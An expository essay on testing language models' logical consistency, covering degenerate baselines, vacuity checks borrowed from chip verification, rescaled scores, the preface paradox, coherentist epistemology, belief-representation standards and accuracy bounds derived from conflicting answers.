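Classical logicians reply that at least one side of a contradiction is always false, so a model that accepts both sides has made a mistake. For sets that contain all their classical consequences, consistency and non-triviality are equivalent, because a contradiction classically entails every statement. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) separates the two by changing the logic. It defines a "degree of triviality", the greatest certainty with which an outright absurdity follows from a set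 of statements. In its logic, a set can contain both p and not-p and still have a degree of zero.

A real model's answers can be inconsistent without being trivial, even if the logic is classical, because the model has not worked out all their consequences. Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences, each paired with its negation. One model accepts both sentences in a single pair, and the all-true model does so in every pair. Requiring at least one rejection would pass the first model despite its error, while requiring perfect consistency would fail both models. The number of contradictory pairs, 1 for the first model and 1,000 for the second, is more useful than either verdict. A paraconsistent logician and a classical one could agree on that count, as long as the test avoids sentences like Priest's.

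A historian might publish a book with 300 claims and be 99% sure of each. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole book is right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She therefore has good reason to accept every claim and also to accept "This book contains at least one error", even though these 301 sentences cannot all be true.

The historian accepts each claim in her book, rejects its negation, and rejects "This book contains no errors". She would pass a test that checks pairs, because she never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but a solver run on all her answers together would find an inconsistency. Paraconsistent logicians cite this "paradox of the preface" as evidence that a rational person can have inconsistent beliefs. A classical logician can answer that "accept" is too crude a word for 99% certainty. If the historian states probabilities instead, 0.99 for each claim and 0.95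 for an error somewhere, her answers are coherent. For large sets of uncertain claims, a tester should therefore either ask for probabilities or avoid treating a joint inconsistency as proof of bad reasoning.

### Borrowing a method from chip design

Engineers can look for empty passes without a list of degenerate models. When a chip design fails a requirement, their software usually supplies a counterexample. Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003) point out in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* that most tools supply nothing comparable when the design passes. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic check for empty passes that covered a limited class of requirements. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to a much wider class in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*.

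To test whether a pass is trivial, an engineer can change part of the requirement to make it harder to meet, then check the design again. For example, the requirement might be "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". Replacing "an acknowledgment" with something impossible means a design can pass only if it never receives a request. Replacing "every request" with "every moment" means a design can pass only if acknowledgments keep coming whether or not there are requests. If the design still passes after either change, the replaced part made no difference to the result, and the original pass is suspect.

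The same check works on a benchmark, but not on a single pair of answers. For "if Pip is a bird, Pip is an animal", one harder version requires the model to reject "Pip is a bird", and the other requires it to accept "Pip is an animal". Any model that passes the original rule meets at least one of these requirements, because there is no other way to pass.

The tester therefore has to apply the rule to several subjects at once. The table uses a sparrow, a dog and a teapot.

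| Model | If X is a bird, X is an animal | No X is a bird | Every X is an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| All-true | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| All-false | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Treats every X as an eagle | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The accurate model passes the rule but fails both harder versions, so both halves of the rule made a difference. Each of the other models passes one of the harder versions. The tester can work this out from the answers already collected.

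Some degenerate models go undetected. Suppose a model accepts both sentences when the name of X has an even number of letters and rejects both when it has an odd number. It then classifies the teapot as a bird and an animal, and the sparrow and the dog as neither. Like the accurate model, it satisfies the rule and fails both harder versions. Detecting it requires a known answer or a rule that compares different subjects.

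The check can also raise false alarms. If the list contained only animals, an accurate model would pass "Every X is an animal" and trigger one. Ben-David and Kupferman report in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some alarms highly informative and others meaningless. In a benchmark, it is best to treat an alarm as a reason to look at the sample and the model's answers, rather than as a failure by the model.

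*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes how engineers can look for some of these problems before they have a design to check. Benchmark designers can do the same before testing any language model. They can look for a rule that the all-true model breaks and another that the all-false model breaks. They can also remove each rule in turn and see whether any new pattern of answers passes. If none does, the rule adds to the rule count without making the test stricter. One rule in each of BeliefBank's pairs of exclusions is redundant in this way.

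### Running the degenerate models first

Trivial baselines have proved useful in testing AI agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, which tests how well agents handle customers' requests, such as changing a flight. Some requests are deliberately impossible, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

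The problem is smaller on τ-bench's retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that 6% were impossible by design. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found, by examining the scoring program without running a language model, that an empty run passes 5 of 115, or about 4%.

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues built an agent to translate code from one database system, Oracle, to another, PostgreSQL. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), they report that an empty translation outscored the agent on every headline measure they had published up to then. One measure compared what the original and translated code printed, and treated two empty outputs as a perfect match. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code. Another measure counted how often PostgreSQL accepted the translation, but PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking that the things it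 refers to exist. As a result, about 78% of the acceptances were no evidence that the translation worked.

They now require any headline measure to rank a reference agent above one that does nothing, and they forbid optimising an agent against a measure that fails this check. They also publish the numerator and denominator of every aggregate score. A consistency test needs more than one trivial baseline, because a model that calls every statement true breaks different rules from one that calls every statement false.

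For a consistency benchmark, the procedure could be:

1. Choose the degenerate models before testing any real one. The list should include at least the all-true, all-false, affirmative-true and negative-true models, and an always-"unknown" model if the test allows that answer.
2. Score them with the same program as the real models. If any gets a perfect score, add a condition that it fails.
3. Publish their scores beside the real ones, and leave 0/0 as 0/0.
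4. For each type of rule, report how many rules there are, how many applied to the model's answers and how many the model broke.
5. Report how often each model answered "true", "false" and "unknown", and how many replies the program could not read.

None of this costs much, because a few lines of code can stand in for each degenerate model. A tester who also wants a single number could rescale the score so that the best degenerate model gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1:

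rescaled score = (score − best degenerate score) / (1 − best degenerate score)

If a model scores 0.90 and the best degenerate model scores 0.75, the result is (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.60. This formula is a proposal, not an established measure. It has the same form as the chance correction that Richardson and colleagues use, with a degenerate model in place of a guesser. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) uses a related ratio to compare simple methods with deep learning, after subtracting from both scores the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always chooses the most common answer.

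The all-true model scores 70.3% on BeliefBank. With that as the baseline, the formula converts Macaw's 72.5% to 0.07 and the 96.0% it reached with a solver's help to 0.87. On the test about the parts of objects, where the all-true model satisfies an average of 75% of the applicable rules, GPT-3 gets −0.93 and Macaw gets −0.39.

The result depends on which models count as degenerate. A model that answers every BeliefBank question as if it were about an eagle would score close to 100%, and using that score as the baseline would make the formula useless. The list of degenerate models should therefore be fixed in advance and limited to models that entirely ignore the subject of each sentence.

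Rescaling also doesn't make it safe to pool different types of rule. Suppose three-quarters of the rules are implications and the rest are exclusions, so that the all-true model scores 0.75. One model satisfies every implication but only 60% of the exclusions. Another satisfies every exclusion but only 87% of the implications. Both score 0.90, which rescales to 0.60, but the first accepts many pairs of incompatible sentences and the second misses many consequences.

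Published results contain splits at least as wide. Of the 12 models that Richardson and colleagues tested, Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, did best on implication, beating chance on 82.8% of the items, but it beat chance on only 17.2% of the negation items. Its average over all five tasks was 48.7%, far from either result.

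## What a non-trivial pass still does not show

Suppose a model passes a test that every degenerate model on the tester's list fails. Its answers break none of the rules, and it did not achieve this by ignoring the questions. The pass alone does not show that the answers are probably true, that the model would be just as consistent on other questions, or that it believes its own answers.

### Consistent and wrong

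In philosophy, coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, any such theory faces the isolation objection. If coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to one another, it is hard to see why a coherent set should match the outside world. There may also be an equally coherent set that is incompatible with the first. For example, a well-plotted detective novel is coherent, and so is a version with a different murderer.

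This objection applies even more strongly to verdict tests, because they check less than coherentists require. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis required each statement in a coherent set to become more probable if the others are true. "John was at the scene of the robbery", "John owns the type of gun that the robber used" and "John deposited a large sum the next day" support one another in this way. Three unrelated statements would also pass a verdict test, since they don't conflict.

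Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations and memories. On this view, these beliefs have some credibility of their own, and coherence adds to it. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that coherence could justify beliefs without any such initial credibility. He thought that if witnesses who have not conferred tell the same story, their agreement is evidence even if none of them is individually credible. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson later proved that this is wrong on the standard definition of independence, although Huemer has since come to doubt that definition.

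To illustrate the proof, suppose there is a 20% chance that John is guilty, and two independent witnesses each name him. If each witness names John with probability 0.6 when he is guilty and 0.2 when he is innocent, the first report raises the chance of guilt to 43% and the second raises it to 69%. But if each names him with probability 0.3 whether or not he is guilty, the chance stays at 20% however many witnesses agree.

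A model's answers are not independent of each other. They come from the same network and the same training text, so a mistake in that text can produce several wrong answers that agree. The few known answers that help to exclude degenerate models don't solve this problem. For example, "Pip is taller than Pip" is false in every possible world, so rejecting it doesn't show that a model is right about the actual world. To meet the isolation objection, a tester needs some questions about known facts about the world.

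Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, proved that even when witnesses are credible and independent, no informative measure of coherence always gives the higher score to the set of reports that is more likely to be true, other things being equal. In computer simulations, though, the more coherent set was usually more likely to be true. Coherence can therefore be useful evidence about forecasters in general but still mislead in a particular case.

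Wen and colleagues found such a case when they compared Internal Coherence Maximization with human labelling. Each item paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the labeller had to pick the one more likely to be by the man. Five people labelled 48 training examples and 100 test examples. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 53.8% accurate on the training set and 60% on the test set, compared with 50% for guessing.

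The only consistency rule in this task was that if post A is more likely than post B to be the man's, then B is not more likely than A. Someone could satisfy it by tossing a coin for each pair and sticking to the result. Internal Coherence Maximization, which enforces the same rule, reached 80% accuracy. The rule can't explain the 20-point difference, which presumably came from what the model had learned about how men and women write.

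Inaccurate models can also be consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy on benchmark questions with how often they gave the same answer when the questions were paraphrased. Among larger models, the two had a correlation of 0.79. But some of the least accurate models were also highly consistent, so the plot of consistency against accuracy was U-shaped.

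### Beyond the questions on the test

A model can also pass on the questions a tester happened to choose and fail on others that require the same logic. Gu and Chen's benchmark has 350 families of questions, divided equally among seven kinds of reasoning. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 86.6% of the families. The table gives the percentage of families it got entirely right with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high.

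| Kind of reasoning | Reasoning off | Reasoning on high |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 86 | 100 |
| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| De Morgan's laws | 100 | 100 |
| "All" and "some" | 92 | 20 |
| Inference in several steps | 100 | 100 |
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | 84 | 98 |
| All families | 86.6 | 86.6 |

GPT-5.4 would have appeared perfectly consistent if the test had included only the De Morgan and several-step families. If the test had left out only nested negation ("Is it not the case that it is not true that ...?"), the reported consistency would have been 92.7%.

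Turning on reasoning fixed most of the nested negations, but the model then began to answer "Cannot be determined" to questions about "all" and "some". It did so for 119 of the 250 questions in that category, and was wrong every time. The gains and losses happened to cancel out, so the overall score does not show either change.

Constant answers are not much of a problem in this benchmark. Every family includes a negated version of the question, and in most families the negation reverses the correct answer. One of the exceptions is a family with the premises that if an animal is a dog, it is a mammal, and that this animal is a mammal. The base question is whether the animal is necessarily a dog, and the negated version is whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The correct answer to both is "No", as it is for the other three versions, so a model that always answers "No" counts as consistent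 on this family. If all 50 families of conditional fallacies worked this way, that model would score 14.3%, still far below any real model.

A model may also follow a rule on small problems and break it on larger ones. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described people standing in a line, with clues such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. They then shuffled the clues and rewrote some of them in the opposite direction ("Bob is behind Amy"), which leaves the answer unchanged. With lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting gave both versions the same answer 99.4% of the time. With 2,048 people, the figure was 67%:

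| Reasoning effort, 2,048 people | Original correct | Rewritten correct | Same answer to both | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 0.08 |
| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 0.05 |
| Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 0.13 |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 0.21 |

Length may not be the only cause, because Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the clues at this size. Even a success might not involve much logic. The question is always about the two ends of the line, so a single clue is enough. If Amy is at one end and is in front of Bob, she must be at the front.

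The low-effort row is odd, with the highest agreement and the lowest accuracy. The last column helps to explain it. Jiang and Zhai work out how often two unrelated answers would agree if each were "yes" with the same probability q, the overall share of "yes" answers:

chance agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

They then rescale the measured agreement in the way that Richardson and colleagues do, with chance agreement as the baseline.

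The figures of 82.5% and 0.05 imply that one of the two answers made up about 90% of the replies. The model was therefore close to always giving the same answer, which produced nearly all of its agreement.

Ordinary rewording can also change a model's answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave factual and mathematical questions in several wordings to 13 models, most of them fairly old. They used settings that remove random variation and had people check a sample of the paraphrases. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, because gains on some wordings offset losses on others. But for some combinations of model and benchmark, up to 47% of the questions received conflicting answers.

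*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports larger drops in accuracy, of up to 20 points, when several steps of a problem appear in logically equivalent forms. The models tested included OpenAI's o3.

Yes/no questions miss some failures. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated open-ended questions that models had answered correctly, so that the old answer was no longer correct. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. An unchanged answer is like naming Paris when asked for the capital of France, and again when asked for a city that is not the capital.

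### What coherence contributes to belief

A model that answers every question consistently still might not believe its answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a pattern in a model's activations that a probe can read as "true" or "false" counts as a belief.

- Accuracy: on subjects the model should know about, the pattern mostly marks true sentences as true.
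- Coherence: the markings are consistent, survive rewording, and extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the pattern works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern when it produces text.

A pattern can meet each standard to different degrees. Without a fair amount of coherence, we could not say what the model believes. If the pattern marked "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false, we could not infer much from either marking about what the model believes about the numbers.

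Testing for coherence also exposes patterns that match the truth by accident. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, using sentences without negations. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had not found a general marker of truth.

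But coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs, because many properties other than being believed are also coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein mention being true in some other possible world and being believed by most Westerners. The affirmative-true model's answers are logically coherent as well. Requiring accuracy rules out most other possible worlds. The opinions of most Westerners are harder to rule out, because they match the truth on nearly every settled fact that a tester could check.

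The standard of use requires an experiment on the model's internal workings. A researcher could change the model's internal marking of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it stops recommending an umbrella, the marking affected its answer. A verdict test involves no such intervention, so a pass is evidence for only one of the four standards, and only to the extent that the model's answers reflect its internal workings.

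Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for beliefs in behaviour instead. In one of their three experiments, a model reads about a patient who may have chronic kidney disease and responds to 16 prompts, which ask for a probability, ask whether to test the patient, or offer a bet. They infer a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the responses and use it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. A model that always gave the same response would get no credit, because there would be no order to predict.

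The same approach can find a belief behind answers that look incoherent. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance should accept a bet on it at 2:1 odds, but a model that states 60% might turn the bet down. If the model's stated probabilities and its willingness to bet rise and fall together from case to case, a single degree of belief may explain both, and the model may be bad at turning that belief into numbers or bets. Smolin and Wilder found signs of this in the less capable models.

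### Inconsistent but not irrational

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, give another reason not to equate failure with irrationality. They distinguish being irrational, which means falling short of the standards of reason, from being arational, which means that those standards don't apply, as with a toaster. They argue that a pretrained model may also be arational, because its task is to predict text. The text it learned from is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is doing its task.

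They argue that further training for truthfulness changes this. True statements never contradict one another, so a model whose purpose includes telling the truth has failed if it contradicts itself. They acknowledge that human raters can reward only what those raters believe to be true, which complicates the argument. If the argument is right, the same failed test could reveal a defect in a chatbot but not in the pretrained model it was built from.

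Inconsistency can be reasonable in people too. The historian has 300 well-supported claims but also accepts that her book contains an error. Her case is a version of a puzzle from Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). Makinson quotes a textbook on the foundations of mathematics whose author thanks his colleagues and absolves them of "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". An author whose readers found mistakes in his earlier books has good reason to expect some in the new one.

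Makinson tentatively answers that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admits that this has a perhaps unwelcome consequence, since the author would have to change some beliefs to make the set rational, despite having good reason for each.

Degrees of belief, which remove the historian's conflict, also give a way to judge how serious an inconsistency is. If k statements cannot all be true, at least one is false in every possible case. Their probabilities of being false must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of the statements has a probability no higher than

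(k − 1) / k

This limit is 1/2 for a sentence and its negation, so anyone who accepts both accepts something that is no more likely than not. The limit is 2/3 for Macaw's three answers about magpies, birds and wings. It is 300/301, or 99.7%, for the historian's 301 statements, so she can be nearly certain of each one. A contradiction between two or three verdicts is therefore much stronger evidence of bad reasoning than a conflict that takes hundreds of verdicts to produce. A tester who uses a solver could report how many verdicts each conflict involves.

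*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' beliefs were rarely exactly coherent even when treated as probabilities, though most needed only modest adjustments to become so. Nearly all models would fail a test that demanded exact coherence, so their results would show little about how they differ.

### What a failure proves

If the tester's rules are true, an inconsistency proves that at least one verdict is wrong, whether or not the inconsistency is irrational. Finding out which one requires information from outside the test. In Macaw's case, this could come from looking at a magpie.

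Restoring consistency without such information can make matters worse. The historian could make her book consistent by deleting the sentence that says it contains an error. But that sentence is about 95% likely to be true, and deleting it would leave every mistake in the book.

Failures also limit how accurate a model can be, and the tester can calculate the limit without an answer key. If a model gives different answers to two versions of a yes/no question that should have the same answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Therefore:

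accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of pairs with conflicting answers) / 2

The table applies this to three of Jiang and Zhai's results and to the human labels from Wen and colleagues' test set. The human labels would conflict if a labeler named a different post as the man's when the order changed.

| Source of the answers | Conflicting pairs | Highest possible accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 1,024 people in line | 32.7% | 83.7% | 73.1% |
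| GPT-5.4, high effort, 2,048 people | 33.0% | 83.5% | about 80% |
| GPT-5.4, low effort, 2,048 people | 17.5% | 91.3% | about 59% |
| Human labels, blog posts | 0% | 100% | 60% |

GPT-4.1's limit is fairly informative, because the conflicts alone imply that at least 16% of its answers were wrong, and the true figure was 27%. The difference comes from pairs in which it got both versions wrong, which comparing the two answers cannot detect. The human labels contain no conflicts, so the formula allows any accuracy up to 100%.
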